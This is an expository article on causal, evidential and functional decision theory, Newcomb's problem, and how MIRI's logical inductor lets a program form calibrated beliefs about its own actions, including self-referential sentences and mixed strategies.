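# Self-prediction and decision theory for agents that learn logical facts

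## Two decision theories and an agent whose action is a mathematical fact

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure what they will lead to. The two main accounts are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, an agent takes the action with the best expected consequences, holding fixed whatever the action does not influence. Under EDT, it takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, which is roughly the action that would be the best news. The two theories give the same advice for most everyday choices, but they can differ in Newcomblike problems, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines as problems where an action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect.

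The debate over such problems is more than fifty years old and is mostly about human agents. An agent can also be a computer program, whose next action is the output of a computation and so is as definite as a digit of pi. The program may be unable to work out that action before acting, but it can still assign a probability to each possible action. The quality of this self-prediction affects which action is best under each of the two theories.

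### Conditioning and intervention

Both theories score an action by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities must depend on the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His reasoning is wrong because studying raises his chance of passing.

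The theories differ over what "the probability of an outcome if I take the action" means. Write $a$ for an action, $o$ for an outcome and $U(o)$ for its utility. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability:

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o), \qquad P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}$$

CDT uses the probability of the outcome under an intervention that brings the action about:

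$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(a))\,U(o)$$

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the gap with an agent who can pick up either a one-dollar bill or a hundred-dollar bill. If we learn that she took the one-dollar bill, we infer that she had a reason; perhaps someone nearby is buying one-dollar bills for a thousand dollars each. If we ask instead what would happen if she were to take the one-dollar bill, we conclude that she would be poorer than if she took the hundred.

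A causal diagram makes the difference exact. It consists of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, without loops, together with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The product of these probabilities is the joint distribution over everything in the diagram. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, describes a substance Y whose users get disease X less often than other people do. Perhaps Y does nothing, and people who care about their health (C) both take Y and exercise, and the exercise protects them. The diagram is then Y ← C → X, and the distribution is

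$$P(c, y, x) = P(c)\,P(y \mid c)\,P(x \mid c).$$

Suppose that half the population is careful about its health, that 80% of careful people and 20% of the others take Y, and that 10% of careful people and 30% of the others get the disease. Conditioning on a person taking Y keeps the whole product but restricts it to the cases in which she takes Y. Of the people who take Y, 80% are careful, so their risk is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14, against 0.26 for people who do not take it. Intervening deletes the factor $P(y \mid c)$ and fixes $y$, which leaves $P(c)\,P(x \mid c)$. The risk is then 0.20 with or without Y. A randomised trial measures the risk under intervention. Its participants take Y because the experimenter pays them to, so their taking it is not evidence of how they live.

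The formal definition in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) shows that CDT requires more input than EDT. EDT's conditioning needs only a probability distribution, while CDT's do-operator is defined only for a distribution that comes with a causal diagram.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an opaque box and a clear box that holds 1 unit of utility. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. She put 10 units in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

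| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Let the predictor be right with probability $r$, whichever action the agent takes. The opaque box is full with probability $r$ conditional on one-boxing and $1 - r$ conditional on two-boxing. Under EDT, one-boxing scores $10r$ and two-boxing scores $10(1 - r) + 1 = 11 - 10r$, so one-boxing scores higher whenever $r$ exceeds 0.55. At 99% accuracy, the figure in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, one-boxing scores 9.9 and two-boxing scores 1.1.

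CDT uses the diagram prediction ← disposition → action, where the disposition is whatever feature of the agent the predictor examined. Intervening on the action cuts the arrow into it and does not change the prediction. If $q$ is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing scores $10q$ and two-boxing scores $10q + 1$, so two-boxing scores higher by 1 for every value of $q$.

One-boxers argue that people who take one box nearly always leave with more. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the two-boxers' reply with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. On this view, one-boxers are richer because that box was already full when they chose, and taking only one box cost them 1.

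The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure. Two players in separate rooms each cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. On the scale used above, both get 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting gets a player 1 more whatever the copy does, so two causal decision theorists both defect and get 1 each. Two evidential decision theorists cooperate, since each takes her own cooperation as a sign of the other's, and they get 10 each. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) uses a one-shot prisoner's dilemma as a case against CDT. An intervention on one player's action leaves the other's unchanged, which amounts to assigning the other player a probability of cooperating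 that doesn't depend on what the first does, and that is an odd thing to believe about a copy.

### Logical uncertainty about one's own output

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic or computation already settles but that the reasoner has not worked out. For example, someone who has not looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten, even though the digit is fixed and anyone with a computer can find it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it gives every provable statement probability 1 from the start. The digit example comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), which introduced logical inductors, computable processes that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and that no efficient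 betting strategy can exploit without limit.

The output of a deterministic program is a fact of the same kind. Given the code and the input, "this program returns *one-box* on this input" is true or false in the same way as a claim about the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a decision function that outputs *cooperate* on some input does so of logical necessity. When the program is an agent and the input is everything it has observed, such a statement is about what the agent will do next.

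The program cannot find out its action in advance by simulating itself. It can contain its own source code without paradox, by a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, so it could run a copy of itself on the present input. But a faithful copy reaches the same instruction and starts another copy, and so on, so none of them ever returns. A time limit does not help. If the program acts at step one million and begins a step-by-step simulation of its full run at step ten, the simulation will still be running when the program has to act. Some programs also cannot rely on a shortcut that forecasts the action without a simulation, because a program that looks up the forecast and then does something else makes the forecast false. The program can still have a probability for each action, as it can for the digit of pi, and these are the agent's action probabilities.

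Some philosophers deny that an agent can assign probabilities to her own acts while she is deliberating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction in this way. James Joyce replied that a deliberator may assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts, and that CDT can in any case do without probabilities for acts. EDT cannot, because its formula divides by $P(a)$. Levi's objection has less force against a program, because a programmer can build one that assigns a probability to the sentence about its own output.

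### What the usual verdicts take for granted

With the payoffs above, EDT favours one-boxing only if the agent's probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.1. The size of that gap depends on what the agent believes about itself, which the story of the two boxes leaves out. The usual summary, that EDT one-boxes and CDT two-boxes, therefore relies on an assumption about those beliefs in the case of EDT.

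Suppose that the predictor reads the agent's disposition without error, and that the agent acts against its disposition one time in a hundred. The predictor is then right 99% of the time. An agent that gives each disposition a probability of one half arrives at the earlier figures, 9.9 against 1.1, and takes one box. Now let the agent know that it has a one-boxing disposition. The opaque box is full whichever way it goes, and EDT favours two-boxing by 11 to 10. If it knows that it has a two-boxing disposition, EDT favours two-boxing by 1 to 0. The predictor is as accurate as before, and EDT's advice has reversed. (An agent that acts on the advice in the first of these cases can hardly have the disposition it started with. Ratifiability, the requirement that a choice still look best once the agent knows it will make it, rules such cases out.)

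Schwarz points out that a predictor can also be fallible because it has only partial access to the agent's disposition, even if that disposition completely determines the action. An agent that knows its disposition in such a case also knows its action, so the alternative has probability zero and the EDT formula is undefined for it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an agent certain it will one-box does so because it has nothing to compare one-boxing with, and that the same reasoning applies to an agent certain it will two-box.

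Unlike a person, a program may have its own source code and a full record of its observations, which could be all the information the predictor had. Then no hidden physical fact links the action to the prediction. Both depend on what the code returns, much as two separate calculators show the same sum, and the agent is uncertain about the prediction only to the extent that it is uncertain about that computation. An ideal reasoner with no logical uncertainty would give its own action probability 1 and could not condition on the other action, which would have probability 0. So the claim that EDT one-boxes assumes an agent that is unsure of its output and still treats its action as evidence about the prediction when it chooses. Whether a program meets these conditions depends on how it handles logical uncertainty.

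CDT also makes an assumption, since an intervention requires some influence on the action that is independent of the action's other causes, like the experimenter's payment in the trial of substance Y. Schwarz objects that there may be no such influence on an agent whose choice is fully determined, such as a robot. He proposes dropping interventions and returning to the approach of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, which averages over hypotheses about things the action cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty, and the scores are still $10q$ and $10q + 1$.

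That still leaves open which things the action cannot affect. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third theory, functional decision theory. In it, the agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, which is a mathematical fact, rather than on the physical action as in CDT. The prediction then varies with the choice, so the agent one-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to work out what else would change if a mathematical fact were different.

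Many informal arguments about these cases use a causal diagram for CDT and a probability distribution for EDT without checking that the two describe the same problem. If the agent in the diagram has observed every direct cause of its action, then in any distribution that fits the diagram, the action is independent of an earlier prediction, given the agent's observations. Pairing this diagram with a distribution in which one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99 means applying the two theories to different problems, so their different answers are not evidence that the theories disagree.

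To compare EDT and CDT, we need to give both the same distribution, factored according to the same diagram, and the same account of what the agent knows about its own program. EDT conditions on the action. CDT does too, but first deletes the factor that ties the action to its causes. *Conditioning and Intervening* (Glymour and Meek, 1994) argues that much of the debate between the two theories is misplaced because it depends on this distinction. The deletion changes nothing when things correlate with the action only because the action causes them. An agent that already knows how likely it is to take each action may have little more to learn about itself from the action it takes, which raises the question of what the two theories would still disagree about.

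## How a logical inductor forms beliefs about its own beliefs

The logical inductor is the main model of an agent that predicts its own output. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their paper *Logical Induction* describes it as a market in mathematical sentences, whose prices are the inductor's probabilities. A single condition on this market determines how well the inductor predicts both other programs and itself.

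### Sentences as shares

The market needs a formal theory that can describe computer programs, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Each sentence $\varphi$ in the theory's language has a share that pays 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 otherwise. On day $n$ the inductor posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1, at which it will buy or sell shares. A price of 0.75 means the inductor gives the sentence a probability of 75%. The days are stages of a computation, and later days get more computing time.

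A theorem prover runs alongside the market and keeps a growing list of proved sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$. For instance, $D_n$ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The prover is slow, and the inductor is meant to price sentences sensibly long before the prover reaches them.

A trader is a strategy for betting against the posted prices. For each day, it specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. It is efficient if a program can write out its instructions for day $n$ in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. The quantities must also vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys a sentence at one price and sells it at another must do neither at some price in between.

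On any given day most sentences are still open, so the value of a trader's holdings depends on how they turn out. Call a world plausible on day $n$ if it makes every sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in $D_n$ true. Write $W(\cdot)$ for the value of a set of holdings in world $W$, and $T_i$ for the trades of day $i$, including the cash paid or received. The trader exploits the market if the set

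$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited sum and its possible winnings grow without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover lists the theorem, the trader has risked 0.5 for each day so far. After that it gains 0.5 a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theory proves "A or B" but can neither prove nor disprove A or B individually. If A is priced at 0.2 and B at 0.3, ten shares of each cost 5 in total and pay at least 10 in every plausible world once the prover has listed "A or B".

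The condition is a weaker form of the one in the classical argument for the laws of probability, which says that a rational person should not be open to a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for the person who accepts it however things turn out. But a bookie who knows a single logical fact that the other person doesn't can make a Dutch book against her, as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, so only a logically omniscient reasoner would be safe. A logical inductor may lose money to such a bookie, as long as it doesn't lose without limit to an efficient one.

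*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the inductor to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient bettors, and found that the other ten follow.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

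*Logical Induction* proves by construction that, for every list of theorems, some computable market meets this condition. This is not obvious, because traders react to the same prices that are supposed to withstand them.

The construction starts with a single trader. Given its strategy for the day, consider the rule that raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of each sentence it would sell:

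$$V(\varphi) \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi) + T(V)[\varphi])\big)$$

Here $V(\varphi)$ is the current price and $T(V)[\varphi]$ is the number of shares the trader would buy at the prices $V$ (negative if it would sell). This rule is continuous because the trader's strategy is. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, any shares the trader buys are priced at 1 and any it sells are priced at 0, so it cannot profit in any world. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$. The gains over all days then add up to less than 1.

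The market has to withstand infinitely many traders, so the algorithm merges them into one. It lists all efficient traders by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. It then makes a copy of each trader for every budget $b = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and scales down the copy's trades so that the copy never loses more than $b$ in any plausible world. The merged trader sums the copies' trades, giving weight $2^{-k-b}$ to the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$, and trader $k$ joins on day $k$. With these weights, the combined losses never exceed 2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and so could the merged trader. Each day the algorithm sets prices that prevent the merged trader from exploiting the market, so no efficient trader can exploit it either.

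### What the prices learn

The other properties are proved by describing a pattern that the prices fail to reflect and then a trader that profits from it. Most of the theorems concern a sequence of sentences $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ that a program can write down efficiently, and the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$. A sentence can be easy to write down even when proving or disproving it would take an enormous computation.

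For every sentence $\varphi$, the price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ converges to a limit as $n$ grows. If the price kept swinging from below $p - \varepsilon$ to above $p + \varepsilon$, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least $2\varepsilon$ on each swing. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for every theorem, 0 for every sentence the theory refutes, and strictly between 0 and 1 for every sentence the theory cannot settle.

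**Provable patterns.** If every $\varphi_n$ is a theorem, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1, and if the theory refutes every $\varphi_n$, it tends to 0, however long the proofs are. For example, a program may always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the theory has no general proof of this. Running the program on input $n$ proves that it does so for that input, but the run may take 10 days for one input, 100 for the next and 1,000 for the one after. For large $n$, the inductor still gives the $n$th statement a probability near 1 by day $n$. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy a share for less than $1 - \varepsilon$, wait for the run to finish and collect 1.

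The inductor also learns how sentences are related before it can tell which are true. If the theory proves for each $n$ that exactly one of $k$ sentences holds, the sum of their prices on day $n$ tends to 1. For the program above, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" eventually add up to about 1. The same is true of the sentences about which action an agent's program will return.

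**Pseudorandom frequencies.** Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient observer can use. To define them, take weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum. They pick out part of the sequence, possibly in a graded way, and an efficient program must be able to specify them as a continuous function of the prices so far. Let each $\varphi_n$ be a sentence that the theory can prove or refute, and let $\text{Thm}(\varphi_n)$ be 1 if it is a theorem and 0 if not. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if

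$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,\text{Thm}(\varphi_i)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} = p$$

for every such choice of weights. So no efficient way of selecting sentences yields a part of the sequence with more truths, or fewer, than the rest. When this holds, $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to $p$. If nobody can efficiently predict certain very late digits of pi, for example, the inductor comes to give each of them a 10% chance of being a 7, and holds that price until it can compute the digit.

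A related theorem does not assume randomness. For any efficiently written sequence of sentences that the theory can settle, and any weights of this kind, the weighted average of price minus truth value comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If that average converges, it converges to 0. The prices therefore have no lasting bias that an efficient observer could detect.

### Conditional prices and expected values

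The price of $\varphi$ conditional on $\psi$ is $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi \wedge \psi) / \mathbb{P}_n(\psi)$, capped at 1. The cap is needed because an inductor may not yet have learned that $\varphi \wedge \psi$ can't be more probable than $\psi$. It could price the conjunction at 0.12 and $\psi$ at 0.01, for a ratio of 12. The prices conditional on $\psi$ form a logical inductor for the theory with $\psi$ added as an axiom, so they have all the properties above. If $\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)$ is 0, the conditional price is 1 by convention, whatever $\varphi$ is. This is a problem for an agent that conditions on an action it is sure not to take, and exploration is one remedy.

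An agent also has to estimate quantities, such as the utility it will receive. *Logical Induction* defines a logically uncertain variable as a formula that, provably, exactly one number satisfies. An example is the output of a long computation. For a variable $X$ with a value between 0 and 1, the expected value on day $n$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{P}_n(\text{"}X > i/n\text{"})$$

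On day 4, for example, the formula averages the prices of "$X > 0$", "$X > 1/4$", "$X > 1/2$" and "$X > 3/4$". If the inductor is sure that $X$ is either 0.5 or 1 and gives each a probability of 0.5, these prices are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the expected value is 0.75. The usual method of multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results could give a total above 1 if the inductor had not yet worked out that $X$ has only one value.

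The expected value of each variable converges as $n$ grows. For efficiently written sequences of variables, the expected value of a weighted sum approaches the weighted sum of the expected values if the weights stay within fixed bounds. The expected value of a variable that is 1 when $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise approaches the price of $\varphi_n$. Variables are restricted to values between 0 and 1 only for convenience. The payoffs in Newcomb's problem, which run from 0 to 11, can be divided by 11 to fit this range.

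### Prices of sentences about prices

A program computes the inductor's prices, so "the price of $\varphi$ on day $n$ is above 0.7" is a sentence in the same language as $\varphi$ and has its own price. The inductor is guaranteed to price sequences of such sentences well, but it may misprice any single one on day $n$ because it may not yet have learned how that sentence relates to $\varphi$.

Take an efficiently written sequence of sentences $\varphi_n$, and let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be lower and upper bounds, which may depend continuously on the prices. Choose any efficiently computable sequence of positive margins $\delta_n$ that shrinks to 0. The introspection theorem then provides a sequence of errors $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to 0, such that for every $n$:

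- if $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ lies between $a_n + \delta_n$ and $b_n - \delta_n$, the price of "$a_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b_n$" on day $n$ is above $1 - \varepsilon_n$;
- if $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ lies outside the range from $a_n - \delta_n$ to $b_n + \delta_n$, that price is below $\varepsilon_n$.

The theorem guarantees nothing about prices within $\delta_n$ of a bound. For example, if the bounds are 0.4 and 0.5 and the margin is $1/n$, then on day 100 the theorem applies to a price of 0.43 but not to one of 0.405, which is within 0.01 of the lower bound. After day 200 the margin is below 0.005, so the theorem applies if the price is still 0.405. The inductor can thus come to know its price to any fixed precision, but on any given day it may be unsure which side of a nearby bound the price is on.

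A second theorem expresses the same idea with expected values. The difference between $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ and the inductor's expectation of $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 0. Today's price also approaches today's expectation of the price on a later day, as long as a simple enough rule picks that day. So the inductor does not keep pricing a sequence of sentences at 0.3 while expecting to price them at 0.6 tomorrow.

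Let $\varphi_n$ be "the agent takes action $a$ on day $n$", for an agent that uses the day's prices to choose. The price of $\varphi_n$ is the probability the agent assigns to taking $a$, and by the introspection theorem the agent comes to know this probability approximately. The agent can be nearly certain that this probability is about 0.4 and still be unsure whether it will take $a$.

### A sentence about its own price

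Self-reference is where one would expect this to break down. Kurt Gödel's diagonal lemma, which lets a formal sentence refer to itself, supplies for each day $n$ a sentence $\chi_n$ that amounts to "my price today is below 1/3":

$$\chi_n \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Suppose the inductor prices each of these sentences at 0.2 on its day. They are then all true. A trader can buy a share for 0.2, wait until the prover has worked out the day's price and confirmed the sentence, collect 1 and buy again. It gains 0.8 each time and never has more than 0.2 at stake. If the inductor instead prices each sentence at 0.5, they are all false, and a trader that sells a share for 0.5 keeps the full 0.5. No other fixed price works either, including 1/3.

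| Price held every day | The sentences are | Who gains | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | true | buyers | 0.8 |
| 0.333 | true | buyers | 0.667 |
| exactly 1/3 | false | sellers | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | false | sellers | 0.5 |

The price therefore has to keep crossing the threshold. Suppose it is 0.333 on a third of the days and 0.334 on the rest, in no predictable order. Someone who buys a share every day gains 0.667 on a third of the days and loses 0.334 on the others, and so roughly breaks even. Someone who sells every day does no better. But a trader could profit by buying at 0.333 and selling at 0.334. Its orders must vary continuously with the price, but they can switch from buying to selling between those two prices. A trader could exploit any other fixed gap in the same way, so the gap must shrink to zero. *Logical Induction* proves that $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)$ tends to 1/3, and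 that the same holds for any rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

Each $\chi_n$ has a definite truth value, so there is no contradiction here. Unlike the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which cannot consistently be true or false, $\chi_n$ is about a number that the algorithm computes on day $n$. Once computed, that number is either below 1/3 or not, and the price of $\chi_n$ later moves to 1 or 0 accordingly. The theorem concerns only the price of each sentence on its own day.

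The algorithm can find a price that balances the market because each trader's purchases and sales must vary continuously with the price. Without this requirement, a trader could buy one share at every price below 1/3 and sell one share at every other price. It would trade at every price, so no price would balance the market. A permitted version might buy $10 \times (1/3 - v)$ shares at price $v$, up to a limit of one share bought or sold. It buys one share at 0.2, sells one at 0.5 and does nothing at 1/3, so the algorithm can set the price at 1/3.

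The same sentences show why the inductor cannot be certain of its own exact price. If the price of $\chi_n$ were slightly below 1/3 and the inductor were sure of this, it would also be sure of $\chi_n$, so the price would be near 1. If the price were 1/3 or slightly more and the inductor were sure of that, it would be sure that $\chi_n$ is false, so the price would be near 0. The inductor does become nearly certain that its price is between 0.33 and 0.34, but it gives a probability of only about 1/3 to the price being below 1/3. Over the long run, the price is below 1/3 on about a third of the days, at least along some sequence of ever later dates. This is consistent with the introspection theorem because the price lies inside the margin around 1/3, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

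If a program takes an action exactly when the probability it assigns to taking that action is below some threshold, then $\chi_n$ becomes a sentence about what the program will do. Agents can use such sentences to decide when to explore, and a probability that stays near the threshold can serve as a mixed strategy.

### An earlier approach without learning

The idea that probabilities can soften the paradoxes of self-reference predates the logical inductor. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then state the liar paradox. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, that a language can come very close to doing this if it refers to the probability of its sentences instead of their truth. MIRI's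 *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Their construction has no days and no traders. It concerns a single assignment $P$ of probabilities to all the sentences of a language that has a symbol for $P$ itself. $P$ cannot be certain of all its exact values, for the reason just given for $\chi_n$. Christiano and his co-authors therefore require certainty only about open intervals. For all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

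$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{"}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{"}) = 1$$

For the sentence "my probability is below 1/3", this forces $P$ to assign a probability of exactly 1/3. $P$ assigns probability 1 to that value lying between 0.333 and 0.334, and likewise for every narrower rational interval around 1/3, but it assigns only probability 1/3 to the value being below 1/3.

A fixed-point theorem shows that such an assignment exists, as one does for the inductor's prices on each day, but the proof gives no way to compute $P$. Like standard probability theory, $P$ also gives every theorem probability 1, so it poorly models an agent that has not yet worked out its own action. The inductor's beliefs about its own beliefs are less exact and become accurate only gradually, but a program can compute them. Christiano's group and Garrabrant and colleagues both avoid the paradoxes by letting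 beliefs about beliefs be probabilistic.

### What the theorems leave out

All of these guarantees are asymptotic. For any positive error, there is a day after which the inductor stays within it, but the theorems put no limit on how late that day is. *Logical Induction* also proves that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days, even if, say, every price on day 23 is set to 0. The condition alone therefore does not constrain the prices on any particular day.

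The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it searches by brute force through possible lists of prices and checks each list against every way of making the traded sentences true or false, which can be $2^k$ combinations for $k$ sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the way the inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent, so it offers little guidance on how a practical reasoner should incorporate new evidence.

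For decision theory, the reliance on sequences matters more than the running time. These theorems give no assurance that an agent facing Newcomb's problem once will predict itself well. They apply to an agent that faces a long series of such problems, one each day, as its inductor improves. Even then, they concern only what the agent will do. When an agent considers an action it will not take, it needs to know what would follow if a deterministic program returned something other than its actual output. *Logical Induction* leaves it unclear whether an inductor gives sensible answers to such questions.

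## Mixed strategies as an agent's beliefs about its own action

In some games, a predictable player loses. Game theory recommends a mixed strategy in these games, which textbooks usually describe as choosing an action by rolling dice. A deterministic program cannot randomize and always takes the action it rates highest. It can still end up with a mixed strategy, because its probability for its own action can settle at a value where both actions have equal expected utility.

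### A payoff that depends on what the agent expects

Suppose a thief can rob one of two houses. The first holds 3 units of loot and the second holds 1. A guard can read the thief's mind. If the thief assigns probability $p$ to robbing the first house, the guard spends a share $p$ of the night there and the rest at the second. The thief gets the loot only if the guard is at the other house, so robbing the first house (action 1) yields $3(1-p)$ on average and robbing the second (action 2) yields $p$. Each action yields less the more the thief expects to take it.

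Now let the thief be a program with a logical inductor. Each day it reads $p$ off the inductor's prices, works out both payoffs and takes the action that pays more, or action 2 if they are equal. The payoffs are equal when

$$3(1-p) = p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

| $p$ | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
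| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 (tie) |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 |

If $p$ stayed below 3/4, the program would take action 1 every day, and traders who bought shares in "the program takes action 1 today" would push the price up. If $p$ stayed above 3/4, it would take action 2 every day, and traders who sold those shares would push the price down. The situation is the same as for the self-referential price sentence, with a threshold of 3/4, so $p$ tends to 3/4.

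The program's action on a given day depends on which side of the threshold the exact price falls, say 0.7499 or 0.7501, but the inductor cannot tell which side that is. It is therefore uncertain about the action even though the program is deterministic.

The belief at the resting point, $p = 3/4$, does not give the highest average payoff. An agent that took action 1 with probability $p$ would get $3p(1-p) + p(1-p) = 4p(1-p)$ on average, which is 1 at $p = 1/2$ but only 0.75 at $p = 3/4$. The program cannot stay at $p = 1/2$ because action 1 then yields 1.5 and action 2 yields 0.5, so the program would choose action 1.

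### An opponent with the same inductor

The guard had direct access to the thief's beliefs. An opponent that runs the same inductor as the agent has the same advantage, because both assign the same probabilities to everything. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors once a day, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the inductor assigns probability 0.5 to the agent playing rock, 0.3 to paper and 0.2 to scissors.

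The opponent expects 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 from rock, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from paper and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 from scissors, so it plays paper. Once the inductor has learned how the opponent chooses, it predicts paper, and the agent plays scissors. But the inductor gave scissors a probability of only 0.2, so traders who buy scissors make money and its price rises. When scissors becomes the most likely move, the opponent switches to rock and the agent to paper, and the price of scissors falls again. The only stable probabilities are one third for each move, at which every move has an expected payoff of 0 for both players.

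### Draws, frequencies and beliefs

The term "mixed strategy" has at least three meanings. It can mean a random draw, as when an agent spins a wheel that lands on "action 1" three times in four. It can mean a long-run frequency, such as taking action 1 on three days out of four. It can also mean the agent's own belief that it will take action 1 with probability 3/4. The thief program has such a belief but does not choose its action by a random draw.

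With a fair wheel, all three agree. The share of days on which it comes up "action 1" approaches 3/4, and an agent that knows the wheel but can't foresee the spin gives action 1 a probability of 3/4. The frequency alone does not guarantee this belief. An agent that repeats a cycle of three days of action 1 and one day of action 2 has the same frequency, but its inductor learns the cycle and gives each day's action a probability near 1. The thief program could not keep to this cycle, because a probability near 1 for action 1 would make it take action 2.

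The belief and the frequency agree when no efficient method can pick out days on which action 1 is more or less common than usual, which is the condition in the inductor's theorem on pseudorandom frequencies. Without this condition, the inductor's prices are still unbiased in the long run, but this guarantees only that the share of days on which the thief program takes action 1 repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 3/4. The belief may be badly off on a single day or early in the inductor's run.

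The difference between a random draw and a belief matters when someone else has more computing power than the agent. A faster computer could predict what the thief will do by calculating whether today's price is 0.7499 or 0.7501, but it could not predict the result of spinning a truly random wheel.

### Why a resting point exists

A belief is self-consistent if holding it leads to behaviour that makes it accurate. Suppose an agent that believes it will take action 1 with probability $p$ then takes it with probability $B(p)$. To have a self-consistent belief, the agent needs a fixed point of $B$, a value of $p$ with $B(p) = p$.

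Brouwer's theorem, which the construction of the inductor also uses, guarantees a fixed point if $B$ is continuous. For a single probability, a continuous curve that starts at or above the diagonal when $p = 0$ and ends at or below it when $p = 1$ has to meet the diagonal somewhere. The thief's curve is not continuous, because it is 1 below 3/4 and 0 from there on, so it jumps over the diagonal without touching it.

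One remedy is to smooth the jump by making the probability of action 1 fall linearly from 1 to 0 as $p$ goes from 0.74 to 0.76. The line crosses the diagonal at about 0.745, and the crossing approaches 3/4 as the sloping stretch narrows.

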